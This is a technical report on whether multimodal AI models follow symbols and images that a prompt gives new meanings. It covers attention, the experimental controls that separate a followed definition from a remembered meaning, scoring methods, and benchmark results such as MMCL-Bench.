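# Symbols and Images Given New Meanings in a Prompt: Whether Multimodal Models Follow Them, and Where They Fail

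## What it means to define a symbol or image in a prompt

Multimodal models are AI systems that take images as well as text, and a prompt is the text and images a user gives the model. Most prompts rely on meanings the model learned in training. Someone who types "remove the lamp", for example, expects the model to know what a lamp is. But a prompt can also introduce a new meaning. Suppose a prompt contains a plain blue square, a sentence saying that the square means "remove this object", and a photograph of a desk with a blue square stuck on the lamp. A model that follows the prompt returns the same desk without the lamp (and presumably without the square). The blue-square rule comes from *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for models that generate images; the desk and lamp are an illustration added here.

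Training gives a model no particular reason to connect blue squares with removal, so if the model removes the lamp because of the blue square, the rule came from the prompt. In this report, a definition in context is a meaning or rule that only the prompt supplies, through a statement or examples, without changing the model itself. The report covers whether models follow such definitions and where they fail.

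### Turning text and pictures into one sequence

A language model works on numbers, so the prompt must first be converted into numbers. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that accepts pictures and text in one prompt and has a list of 32,000 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses these vectors in all later computation.

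Pictures contain no words to cut, so the model cuts them into small squares, or patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, fed such patches as a sequence to a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) sets out the steps that now connect patches to a language model. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each patch $p_i$ into a vector $v_i$. That vector may have the wrong length to sit beside the text vectors, so a further step, the projection $f_\theta$, converts it:

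$$\tilde{v}_i = f_\theta(v_i)$$

The model then puts the converted vectors $\tilde{v}_1, \ldots, \tilde{v}_N$ in a single sequence with the text vectors. A piece of a blue square and the word "remove" are now both vectors at positions in that sequence.

The number of vectors a picture gets depends on the model. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Claude uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels and 1,296 tokens for an image of 1,000 by 1,000, according to Anthropic's image input guide, *Vision*. Some OpenAI models use patches of 32 by 32, according to OpenAI's *Images and vision*. These differences matter when a prompt defines a small symbol. By these figures, each Gemma 3 visual token covers a block of 56 by 56 pixels, so a blue square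 20 pixels wide shares its token with whatever surrounds it. Recent Claude models also shrink an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449 before processing it, which makes a symbol in the corner of a large legend smaller too.

### Attention, weights, and what a prompt can change

The vector for the word "it" starts out the same in every sentence, but what "it" refers to depends on the other words. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) uses a standard example: "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." The model uses attention to update the vector for "it" with information from the vectors at other positions, ideally the one for "animal".

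It works as follows. From each vector the model computes three new ones, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $u$. To update position $i$, it multiplies the query there with the key at every position $j$ (a dot product), which gives one score per position, higher where the two match better. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The new vector $z_i$ is the sum of all the values, each weighted by its share:

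$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. A model runs several of these operations in parallel so that different ones can pick up different relations. The original transformer used eight, according to the survey *Transformer in Touch* (2024). The model then repeats this process over many layers.

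The query for the blue square on the lamp can match the keys of the blue square in the definition and of the words beside it. If it does, the values from "remove this object" are added to the vector for the square on the lamp. This is how a definition can reach the place where it applies, though experiments are needed to show whether this happens in a particular model.

The order of the definition and the photograph also matters. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, describes a mask for models that generate one token at a time. The mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In such a model, a definition that comes after the photograph cannot change the photograph's vectors, but it can affect what follows it, including the answer. Models with a separate encoder that works in both directions, such as Google's T5Gemma 2, do not have this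 restriction.

The numbers that turn vectors into queries, keys and values are among the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. They hold what the model has learned, which Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls parametric knowledge. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different parameters in different tasks, and cites other work against the idea that each fact has a single location. So the weights have no dictionary-like entry for "blue square" that a prompt could delete. A symbol's familiar meaning, or prior, is what the model expects it to mean because of its training data. The basis for that expectation stays in the weights whatever the prompt contains.

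A model's output depends on its weights and its input. The probability of an answer $y$ is $p_\theta(y \mid c)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $c$ is the prompt. Training changes $\theta$, but defining a symbol or image in the prompt changes only $c$, which can be enough to give a very different $y$. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes this as two kinds of memory: parametric memory, which is in the weights, and activation memory, which consists of the keys and values that the model has computed from the prompt so far and stores for later tokens.

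In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in the prompt, without training. The word "learning" slightly overstates it, since nothing remains once the prompt is gone. A definition may seem to persist over a long chat because each new request sends the whole conversation again, as Anthropic notes for Claude.

Models also differ in what they can output. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Claude, for example, can interpret a picture but cannot produce or edit one, so testing the blue square on Claude would require asking it to describe the desk after the rule is applied. A unified multimodal model can also generate images. According to *Decoupled Vision-Language System for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2026), one common way to build such a model is to convert image features into entries from a fixed list, so that it can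 predict the next piece of a picture the same way it predicts the next piece of a word.

### Stating, showing, and leaving it to examples

The simplest way to define a symbol or image is to state its meaning, as in "this square means remove the object". Even this definition has two parts, a sentence that gives the meaning and a picture that shows what the meaning applies to. An and colleagues designed their tasks so that they can't be solved without both parts. The writer can put the picture inside the sentence, where a noun would go, or attach it separately and refer to it as "image 1". With a separate attachment, the model must also work out which picture "image 1" refers to.

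A definition can also appear inside an image, as in a map legend or a rulebook page with icons on the left and explanations on the right. The model then has to read both the symbol and its meaning from the image and pair them by layout, matching each icon with the text beside it rather than the text above it. Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook* has a related example, in which the user sends only a picture with writing and an arrow drawn on it. The writing and arrow give an instruction rather than a definition, but the model also has to read them from the image.

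A prompt can also define a symbol or image through demonstrations (worked examples), without stating the rule. For example, it might show a photograph with a blue square on a mug, then the same scene without the mug. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues call each full example of a task a "shot", so a four-shot prompt has four of them. For tasks that teach names, they also count the "ways" (the number of categories) and the "inner-shots" (the number of different pictures of each category). Three pictures labelled "dax" and three labelled "blicket" make two ways with three inner-shots.

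Examples leave a symbol's meaning more open than statements do. The vanished mug fits the rule "remove the object", but also "remove mugs", "remove anything you can drink from" and "remove the smallest thing on the desk". A second example with a lamp rules out some of these but not others. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's 1960 point that, in theory, a learner faces infinitely many possible meanings for any new word. A model that infers a wrong rule consistent with every example has therefore failed in a different way from one that ignores the prompt.

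### Neutral symbols, invented words and conflicting meanings

The choice of symbol also matters. The blue square is a neutral symbol, chosen because it has no strong familiar meaning in the task. An and colleagues also use a function $f$ that makes an object melt. $f$ has a familiar use in mathematics, but that use doesn't help a model apply it to a photograph of a candle. Neutrality comes in degrees, and a model might take even the blue square as a request to paint something blue.

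Nonce words are invented words, such as "dax", that serve as names for objects. Tür and colleagues used a language model to propose candidates and kept those of exactly three tokens. A tokenizer splits an unknown word into pieces from its vocabulary, so the model has seen the parts of a nonce word before, but not the whole word. The objects that nonce words name range from things that resemble nothing in the world, through hybrids (a cross between a boar and a toaster), to ordinary things like a chair.

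A conflicting symbol is one whose new meaning contradicts its familiar one. For example, a prompt might say that a green light means stop. A prompt can also set a general rule that contradicts the familiar one, as in a *GENIUS* task where an object's colour determines its weight. The chair that Tür and colleagues name "blomwich" is a less obvious case, because the word has no familiar meaning but the object already has a name. If a model still answers "chair", its answer can be called a fallback, which is an answer that follows the familiar meaning even though the prompt has replaced it.

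Falling back on memorised knowledge isn't always a fault. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) points out that people usually want a model to follow the prompt over what it has memorised, but also want it to withstand false information planted in a prompt. A definition is the easier case, because someone who writes "in this task, call this a blomwich" about a chair is making a rule for the task, which doesn't contradict any fact about chairs.

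### How children take up a new word

Psychologists call the human counterpart fast mapping, which *Fast mapping in hominids* defines as the ability to form hypotheses about the meaning of a new form, often after only one or a few exposures. The classic experiment, reported in Carey and Bartlett's *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978), was small, and its results are less clear than its reputation suggests. During ordinary classroom activities, nursery-school teachers asked three-year-olds to choose between two trays by saying something like "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The "chromium" tray was olive green. A child could choose correctly from "not the red one" alone, so the real test came seven to ten days later.

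Eight of the 19 children then picked olive out of nine colours when an experimenter asked for chromium. But so did six of 20 children who had never heard the word, probably because olive looked like the odd one out, and the difference at that point was not statistically significant. Other tests gave clearer signs of learning. One child called olive "crum". Of the eight children who understood a quiz about which words name colours, four accepted "chromium" and rejected the nonsense word "tearval". Carey and Bartlett concluded that half the children had picked up something from a single hearing. Almost half learned nothing, even after two more introductions ten weeks later. Two children came to treat "chromium" as another word for green, which looks a lot like fallback because they attached the new word to a category they already had.

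The comparison between children and models is limited because a prompt tests something closer to a child's first guess at a word's meaning than to the growth of a vocabulary. Carey and Bartlett separated that quick guess from a slow "extended mapping" over later encounters, and children forget a good deal in between. *Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) cites a study in which about 70% of three-year-olds understood a new word right after the lesson, just over 30% a week later and just over 10% after a month. A model with fixed weights doesn't gradually learn or forget a definition in this way, but has it only for as long as the prompt contains it.

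### Where a definition can fail

For a definition to show up in an answer, several things have to go right, roughly in this order:

1. Read. The model has to make out the symbol and whatever gives its meaning. If resizing has turned the blue square into a smudge, nothing later will help.
2. Attach. The meaning has to go to the right item. Given a legend with three icons, a model might read every icon and every caption correctly and still give the blue square the meaning of the red circle.
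3. Infer. This applies when the prompt has examples in place of a statement. A model that sees a mug vanish and settles on "remove mugs" fails here.
4. Hold against the familiar meaning. With a neutral symbol there is little to resist. With the chair there is a lot, and a model might write "blomwich" once and be back to "chair" two sentences later.
5. Carry out. The model has to act on the definition in its answer or its image. It could describe correctly what the square means and then return a photograph with the lamp still on the desk.

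These five stages divide up the task, but they probably don't match five separate steps inside a transformer, where attention mixes information across the input from the first layer on. A wrong answer alone also doesn't show which stage failed. If the lamp stays on the desk, the model may have failed to recognize the square, misinterpreted it, or interpreted it correctly but failed to make the edit. To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs control conditions, such as asking the model in plain words what the square means before it draws anything.

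## How a test tells a followed definition from a remembered meaning

Suppose the model returns the desk without the lamp. It may have followed the rule about the blue square, treated a bright mark on an object as an instruction to remove that object, or, if the prompt had examples, repeated what the last example did. The picture looks the same in each case, so the researcher has to change the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

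### What a correct answer leaves open

Guessing is the easiest of these to allow for. A model that picks blindly among four labels is right 25% of the time, so a score of 30% on a few dozen trials is little evidence of anything more than guessing. Guessing can also make comparisons misleading. *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same puzzles twice, once with the names of shapes and once with pictures of them. When the puzzle was whether two neighbouring shapes matched, the models scored almost the same with words and pictures, but both scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The similar scores therefore don't show that the models handled pictures as well as words.

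Copying is harder to spot. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, measured a copy rate, the share of answers that repeat the label of the most recent demonstration. With no demonstrations, the small open model Qwen2-VL-2B sorted photographs into four classes with 94% accuracy. With one correctly labelled demonstration, accuracy fell to 43%, and 83% of the answers repeated the demonstration's label. Models can also copy the form of an answer. *When Demonstrations Fail*, a 2026 study of audio models, shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the sound clips, and the models kept to the required answer format just as often as before. A one-word answer from the right list may therefore show only that the model has picked up which answers are allowed.

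A model can also answer correctly from prior knowledge. If the prompt labels cats "cat" and the model answers "cat", it would have given the same answer without the prompt. Most of the controls below address this problem.

### Taking out the definition, then the pictures

The simplest control deletes only the definition from the prompt. If the model removes the lamp just as often without the sentence about the blue square, that sentence had no effect. Scores without the needed information can be very low. On *CL-bench* (2026), a set of text tasks that experts wrote around new or obscure material, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 tasks without that material.

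The baseline depends on the scoring, though. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same control on a set of visual tasks, after screening out candidates that looked solvable without the teaching material. With the material, GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode solved 37.5% of the tasks and met 79.3% of the individual marking criteria. Without it, the model solved none of the tasks but still met 41.4% of the criteria, about half the partial credit it earned with the material.

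To test whether the pictures in a definition mattered, a researcher removes only the images and keeps the words, since deleting the whole definition removes both. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built this control into their choice of tasks in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models will describe an image that isn't there and can still reach the right answer. These descriptions showed no noticeable difference from those the models gave with a real image, so a model's fluent description of a blue square is poor evidence that it processed an image of one.

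A fuller version switches the image and the text on and off separately, which gives four conditions. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these conditions to sort test questions by the evidence they need. One example asks about the colour of a sidewalk. The photograph contains the answer, but the question and its options point so strongly to "gray" that a model hardly needs the image. A question tests the combination of picture and words only if models do clearly better when both are present.

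*Mirage Probes* (2026) treats even the comparison of answers with and without the image as a behavioural proxy, because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. A model might give the same answer both times and still have relied on the image when it had one.

### Changing which symbol means what

Swapping two definitions is a strong control that is easy to run. If a blue square means "remove" and a red circle means "duplicate", the researcher runs every photograph again with the two meanings exchanged. A model that follows the prompt has to change its output, while a general tendency to delete anything with a blue mark on it raises the score in one version and lowers it in the other. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a similar test that permutes the labels of classes the model saw in training. Answers are marked by the permuted labels given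 in the prompt, so the model gets no credit for repeating a memorised pairing.

Shuffling the labels, unlike swapping them, leaves no consistent rule to follow, so accuracy should fall if the model uses the picture-label pairs at all. In Rostami's tests, Qwen2-VL-2B scored about the same with shuffled labels as with true ones, which suggests that it mostly ignored which label went with which picture.

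Neutral symbols and nonce words remove the familiar meaning instead of rearranging it. Rostami replaced class names with arbitrary words such as "alpha", so that no model should beat 25% before it has seen a demonstration. But the neutrality of such labels needs checking, because Qwen2-VL-7B scored 50% on pictures of simple shapes with no demonstrations. Some of that may be noise, since each run used about 25 test pictures. The model reached 98% after sixteen demonstrations, so it clearly learned something, but it gained 48 points, not the 73 that an assumed baseline of 25% would give. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that even the label "0" is biased towards "negative". They drew a new assignment of labels for every prompt, which stops such a bias from helping the same class each time.

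A wrong answer is more informative when the symbol's familiar meaning conflicts with the prompt's definition than when the symbol is neutral. If the prompt says that a green light means stop and the model answers "go", the model probably used the familiar meaning. This inference requires at least three possible answers. If the only choices are "stop" and "go", every error is "go", even when the model is guessing at random.

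A fair comparison also needs other controls. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited an octagonal stop sign into a diamond and left the rest of the picture unchanged, so only the shape differed between the ordinary and conflicting cases. They also balanced the answer labels among the demonstrations, so a model would gain nothing by favouring the most common answer.

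### Asking for the same thing in ordinary words

These controls don't help if the model can't do the task itself. A model that fails at "remove the lamp" will also fail when the blue square conveys that request, even if it understands the definition. The test should therefore also give the same request as a plain instruction.

Xue and colleagues show that a low score can mean a model failed to find the rule or couldn't apply it. One of their tasks was to shift a row of seven pictured shapes two places to the left. GPT-5.4 scored 19% when it had to work out the rule from sixteen examples, but 83% when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. It could do the shifting but mostly failed to find the rule. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 4% from examples. With the rule stated, it scored 20% on pictures and 100% when the shapes were given as words. Its 4% is therefore little evidence about how well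 it learns from examples, because it couldn't reliably apply the rule to pictures even when told what it was.

A related control tests whether the model has understood the new rule, so that a misunderstanding isn't mistaken for a failure to apply it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls this a counterfactual comprehension check. For arithmetic in base 9, for instance, the check is to ask which integer comes after a given one. The check has to be simpler than the task, and by the paper's own account, its choices of check rest on intuition. For the blue square, asking which object is about to disappear would be better than asking what the square means, because a model could answer the second question by repeating the sentence in the prompt.

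### A worked example with invented numbers

Together, the controls let a researcher sort failures by cause. In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs each of 100 desk photographs under three conditions. The conflicting symbol is a plus sign, which normally suggests adding something but here means "remove".

| Condition | Successes out of 100 | Further losses | Cause |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Plain instruction, "remove the lamp" | 90 | 10 | Execution |
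| Blue square means "remove" | 75 | 15 | Definition |
| Plus sign means "remove" | 55 | 20 | Conflict |

Even with the plainest request, the model botches ten edits. The blue square asks for the same edit, so the next fifteen failures come from having to get the request through a definition. The plus sign needs a definition as well, and differs from the blue square in having an old meaning that points the other way. That accounts for the last twenty:

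$$(100-90)+(90-75)+(75-55)=10+15+20=45$$

Now suppose that in 30 of the 45 failures with the plus sign, the model adds a second lamp. These are fallback answers. The plus sign produced only 20 more failures than the blue square did, so the 30 fallback answers don't show that the conflict caused 30 failures.

The model failed on 25 photographs with the blue square. If it fails on those same 25 with the plus sign, the plus sign caused only 20 new failures. Even if all 20 show a second lamp, the extra ten second lamps must come from photographs on which the model would have failed anyway. The conflict between meanings changed how the model failed on those ten but did not cause the failures. A model that stopped following the definition might have left the desk unchanged with the blue square, but the plus sign had a familiar meaning, so the model added a lamp.

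The drop of 20 is also a net figure. If the model got five photographs wrong with the blue square but right with the plus sign, it must have done the reverse on 25 others to end up at 55. Using the same photographs throughout lets the researcher count both groups.

The subtraction will always come to 45, but the names in the last column depend on the assumption that the losses are additive. Execution has to account for ten lost trials whether the request is a sentence or a plus sign, and the definition has to account for fifteen whether or not the symbol has an old meaning. This could easily be false. A model might edit less accurately when it also has to interpret an odd symbol, in which case some of the fifteen losses would be due to execution.

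Xue and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on five picture tasks, where it initially scored 38.2%. Telling it to look for a rule shared by the examples lowered its score to 34.2%, and turning on its step-by-step reasoning without that instruction also lowered the score. Doing both raised it to 61.8%, although adding the separate effects would have predicted a drop. The figures 10, 15 and 20 are best taken as a description of these three conditions in this order. A test of 100 photographs would be too small to show that the conflict hurts performance more than the definition does, since the difference of five has a margin of error of about twelve either way.

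Researchers can also classify failures by looking at the wrong answers. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, gave models groups of objects with one odd one out, and the demonstrations showed whether to judge by shape or by colour. If the right answer was "gray" and the model said "star", they counted the error as a wrong rule. If the right answer was "star" and the model said "square", they counted it as the right rule with a wrong result. This method is easy to use, but it infers a rule from a single word. The task had ten colours and four shapes, so a model guessing at random among all the labels would name a colour about 70% of the time, and on colour trials those guesses would look as if the model had understood the rule.

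### Recognising a task and learning one

Demonstrations add a difficulty that stated definitions don't have. Suppose a prompt shows several film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative". The model might learn from the pairs what the labels mean. Or it might recognize the task as sentiment classification, which it can already do, and ignore which label goes with which review. Pan and colleagues call this task recognition, and they call learning a new mapping from the pairs task learning.

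They put the distinction in a formula. Let $x$ be the new input and $P$ the list of example pairs. Let $X$ be the example inputs on their own and $Y$ the labels on their own. When only task recognition is at work, the probability of an answer $y$ satisfies

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, P) = p_\theta(y \mid x, X, Y)$$

The left side contains the examples as input-label pairs, while the right side lists the inputs and labels separately. If the two sides are equal, the pairing does not affect the answer.

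Pan and colleagues measured the two abilities on 16 text classification datasets under three conditions. The first used correct labels, so the model could use both abilities. The second used randomly drawn labels, so only recognition could help. The third replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and gave no hint of the task in the prompt, so the model had to learn the mapping.

With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight randomly labelled examples, beat guessing by about ten points. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but scores rose with model size and the number of examples. Given sixteen examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with real ones.

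These are old models and the tasks had no pictures, but the distinction also applies to multimodal models. In Rostami's tests, SmolVLM-2B named simple shapes with 100% accuracy both before and after eight demonstrations, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the real names. When the labels were arbitrary words, its accuracy rose from 28% to 32%, barely above chance.

Pan and colleagues found that numbers and letters, perhaps because they are more common in training data, worked better as labels than characters such as "@" and "#". A neutral symbol may therefore lower performance by itself, and some of the fifteen losses in the invented example could come from the square being unfamiliar. Pan and colleagues also concede that learning an abstract label might be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back to concepts from training. Abstract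 labels rule out recall of the particular mapping, but they can't show that the model is doing something wholly new.

### The lion called "dog"

Some tests of visual in-context learning pair pictures with the wrong names, such as photographs of lions labelled "dog". The model then sees a new lion and should answer "dog". Wang and colleagues object that this reduces to a text-only problem. The model can already recognise a lion and name it, so it only has to learn from the demonstrations that "lion" means "dog" and replace one word with the other.

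The model needs the new photograph only to get the word "lion". Replacing every photograph with that word would leave the puzzle unchanged.

There is good evidence that models work this way when they can. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to match a shape in one image to one of four shapes in another. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 99.7% with familiar shapes such as stars and circles, and 57.1% with random squiggles. When it reasoned step by step, its score on squiggles fell to 37.7%, while its score on familiar shapes stayed at 99.9%. Yet comparing the model's internal vectors picked the right squiggle 86.1% of the time, so those vectors contained much of the needed information.

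Changing the labels isn't enough to answer the objection. Rostami's arbitrary words prevent a model from recalling the label, but it can still recognize an airplane and look up the new word for it. *TwinICL* is open to the same objection, and its results show how well words can substitute for pictures. When Xue and colleagues added the names of the shapes beneath each picture, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score rose from the 61.8% mentioned above to 97.0%.

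Better designs leave the model without a name for the image or make the name useless. Squiggles, unknown faces and the fully novel objects of Tür and colleagues have no ready name. This only partly prevents substitution, because a description such as "the blob with two horns" can serve as a name, and Shahgir and colleagues found that models matched new shapes better after being taught arbitrary names for them. A more reliable design uses a question that can't be answered correctly from the object's name. Wang and colleagues show a peacock with three legs and ask how many legs are visible. The word "peacock" suggests two, so a model that substitutes the word for the image gets the answer wrong. Tasks that depend on position have a similar advantage, because the words "blue square means remove" don't specify where the square is in the photograph.

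How much the objection matters depends on the claim. A model that turns "lion" into "dog" by way of words has still followed a definition, which is all many users need. But this doesn't show that the model can give a meaning to something it has no word for.

### Scoring the answer

Exact match checks whether the model's answer is the same as the correct one, allowing for some minor differences. Xue and colleagues, for example, ignored capitalization and accepted "diamond" for "rhombus". The method takes little work, and anyone who repeats it on the same answers gets the same score, but it counts a right answer in the wrong form as a mistake.

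Rostami therefore also recorded how many answers matched no label. For Qwen2-VL-2B that share stayed at zero while accuracy halved, so the model was choosing wrong labels. In two other small models the share reached 90 to 98%, so much of their apparent collapse was a failure to produce a usable answer. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less clear. Its accuracy on photographs with ordinary labels fell from 88% to 12% after four demonstrations, well below the 25% expected from guessing, although it could learn arbitrary labels. Rostami takes this as a sign that the two abilities are separate. But the runs with arbitrary labels used a stricter prompt that demanded a single word, because the larger commercial models tended to be wordy, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the contrast. The 12% also comes from a single run.

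Longer answers need a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one missed criterion fails the task. On the full *MMCL-Bench*, GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode met 76.6% of the criteria but solved only 26.5% of the tasks. All-or-nothing scoring alone could produce a gap this large. If every task had five independent criteria and the model met each with probability 0.766, it would meet all five about 26% of the time, since $0.766^5 \approx 0.26$. Pass rates also depend on the share of criteria required to pass. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), the pass rates of all ten models fell steadily as that share rose from 60% to 100%.

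The strict score is closer to what a user cares about, because getting one step of a repair manual wrong may leave the machine broken. The looser score shows how close the model came, but it includes criteria that the model could meet without the definition. It would help to report results separately for the criteria that a model can meet only by using the definition.

The rubric is often applied by another model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) summarises research finding that model judges can be swayed by the order of the answers, and that they favour long answers and their own output. It also reports that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as humans agreed with each other, so model judges can still be useful. A more troubling finding is that, across more than 350 models, the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came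 from different companies, so judges that agree may all be wrong for the same reason.

In *MMCL-Bench*, pairs of judge models agreed on more than 90% of the criteria. Chen and colleagues gave the judges only the answer and the rubric, so the judges couldn't misread the pictures, but they also couldn't notice when a criterion was wrong. How well judge models agree with people depends on the rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people. On task quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. A criterion such as "Is the lamp gone?" is therefore safer than "Does the picture respect the rule?" A judge model could also share the weakness being tested and mark a picture by what a plus sign usually means.

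Comparing log-probabilities avoids judging a written answer. Tür and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities a model gave to the tokens of a nonce word, and did the same for the object's ordinary name. This can reveal a leaning towards the new name even when the model writes the old one. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so they could use it only on the three open models of the five they tested.

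They argue that comparing the two names also controls for repetition of a recent word, because repetition would make both names about equally likely. This seems doubtful, because the nonce word has just appeared in the prompt and the ordinary name usually hasn't, so a tendency to repeat recent words would favour the nonce word. A second nonce word, attached to another object in the same prompt, would make a better comparison.

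Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can mislead too. Suppose a nonce word has three tokens with log-probabilities of −6, −0.1 and −0.1, so the first is unlikely but the other two are very likely once it is there. The average is about −2.1, which is higher than the −3 of an ordinary one-token name. But the nonce word's total is −6.2, so the model is about 25 times more likely to write the ordinary name.

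## Reading a definition from pictures and diagrams

A model has to read a definition before it can follow it, and a picture can be much harder to read than a sentence. The rule may be a drawing in a forty-page manual, which the model has to find and interpret. The model also has to read the new photograph accurately. If it misidentifies the objects on a desk, it removes the wrong one even when it applies the rule correctly.

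### Boards, manuals and frames

Chen and colleagues released *MMCL-Bench* in May 2026 to measure how well models do this. Each of its 102 tasks has teaching material that contains the rule, a new case, a request that doesn't state the rule, and a list of marking criteria. The model answers in text.

The tasks fall into three categories. In the rule-system tasks, the material sets out a modified board game, a card game or an invented visual notation, and the model applies it to a new position. The procedural tasks use assembly manuals, interface specifications and operating instructions, and the model might have to name the next step or list the defects. In the third category, which the paper calls empirical discovery, the material doesn't state the rule. One such task shows a sheet of frames from a normal factory run and another from a faulty run, then asks about a new sequence. GPT-5.4 in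 its "thinking" (reasoning) mode answered correctly, identifying that the process sorts pieces by colour and that a red piece was entering the blue output area.

The scores below for all tasks and for each category are all-or-nothing.

| Model | All tasks | Rule systems | Procedures | Empirical discovery | Criteria met |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 thinking | 26.5% | 32.7% | 18.8% | 23.8% | 76.6% |
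| Qwen 3.6 Plus thinking | 20.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% | 4.8% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 thinking | 19.6% | 20.4% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 thinking | 16.7% | 20.4% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 15.7% | 16.3% | 12.5% | 19.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.7% | 22.4% | 9.4% | 4.8% | 59.9% |

The best model solved 27 of the 102 tasks. It often failed a task because it missed a single coordinate, table row or manual step. In one kind of task, for example, motion passes along a chain of gears and stops at a broken one, and the model has to give the state of every gear. If it gets one gear wrong, its answers for the later gears may be wrong too, even if it interpreted the rule correctly.

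The category scores are imprecise because the categories are small. The percentages fit a split of 49, 32 and 21 tasks, so 23.8% on empirical discovery means five tasks solved, and GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning solved one. Even the overall score of 26.5% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The choice of judge adds uncertainty, since pairs of judge models agreed on whether an answer had solved its task 87% to 91% of the time. On 102 tasks, that would leave roughly ten to thirteen verdicts in dispute, more than the six tasks by which GPT-5.4 thinking leads the next model.

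Chen and colleagues also ran two of the models as agents, which let them interact for longer and gave them more chances to go back to the pictures. GPT-5.4 thinking solved 32 tasks (31.4%), up from 27, and met 80.3% of the criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 20 solved tasks to 19. Looking at the pictures again may therefore help some models, though a gain of five tasks could be partly luck. Chen and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so it is also hard to judge how low these scores are.

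### Putting the pictures into words

To find out where the failures begin, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 thinking on 24 of the tasks, each in several versions. In some versions, called oracle conditions, they gave the model one step of the reading already completed to see whether that step was causing the failures.

One version kept all the pictures and added a written description of the new case, which gave the relevant coordinates, colours and positions but not the answer. A second also described the teaching material in words. A third gave the model only the written descriptions.

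| What the model received | Tasks solved (of 24) | Criteria met |
|---|---:|---:|
| The original task | 9 (37.5%) | 79.3% |
| The new case without the teaching material | 0 (0%) | 41.4% |
| The original, plus the new case in words | 15 (62.5%) | 85.0% |
| The original, plus everything in words | 18 (75%) | 89.3% |
| Words only | 18 (75%) | 87.1% |

The zero in the second row is mostly a result of the screening. Most of the 24 tasks are synthetic, and Chen and colleagues had revised or dropped any synthetic task that an agent could solve without its material. The zero therefore doesn't show how often a model could solve tasks without such material in ordinary use.

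The other rows help show whether models misread rules or misapply them. The model failed 15 tasks in the original version, nine when the new case was described in words, and six when the teaching material was also put into words. The simplest interpretation is that reading the pictures was the obstacle in nine of the 15 failures, since the other six remained when there were no pictures left. Chen and colleagues trace some of those six to long chains of updates, where the model has to choose an element, exclude it from later choices, move something and repeat. They attribute a few others to strict wording in the criteria.

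Describing the new case produced the larger gain, which suggests that the model had more trouble with the new position than with the rule. But 24 tasks are too few to be sure. If six tasks went from wrong to right and none went the other way, coin tosses would give a result that lopsided about 3% of the time. For the three further tasks gained by putting the teaching material into words, the probability is 25% on the same assumption.

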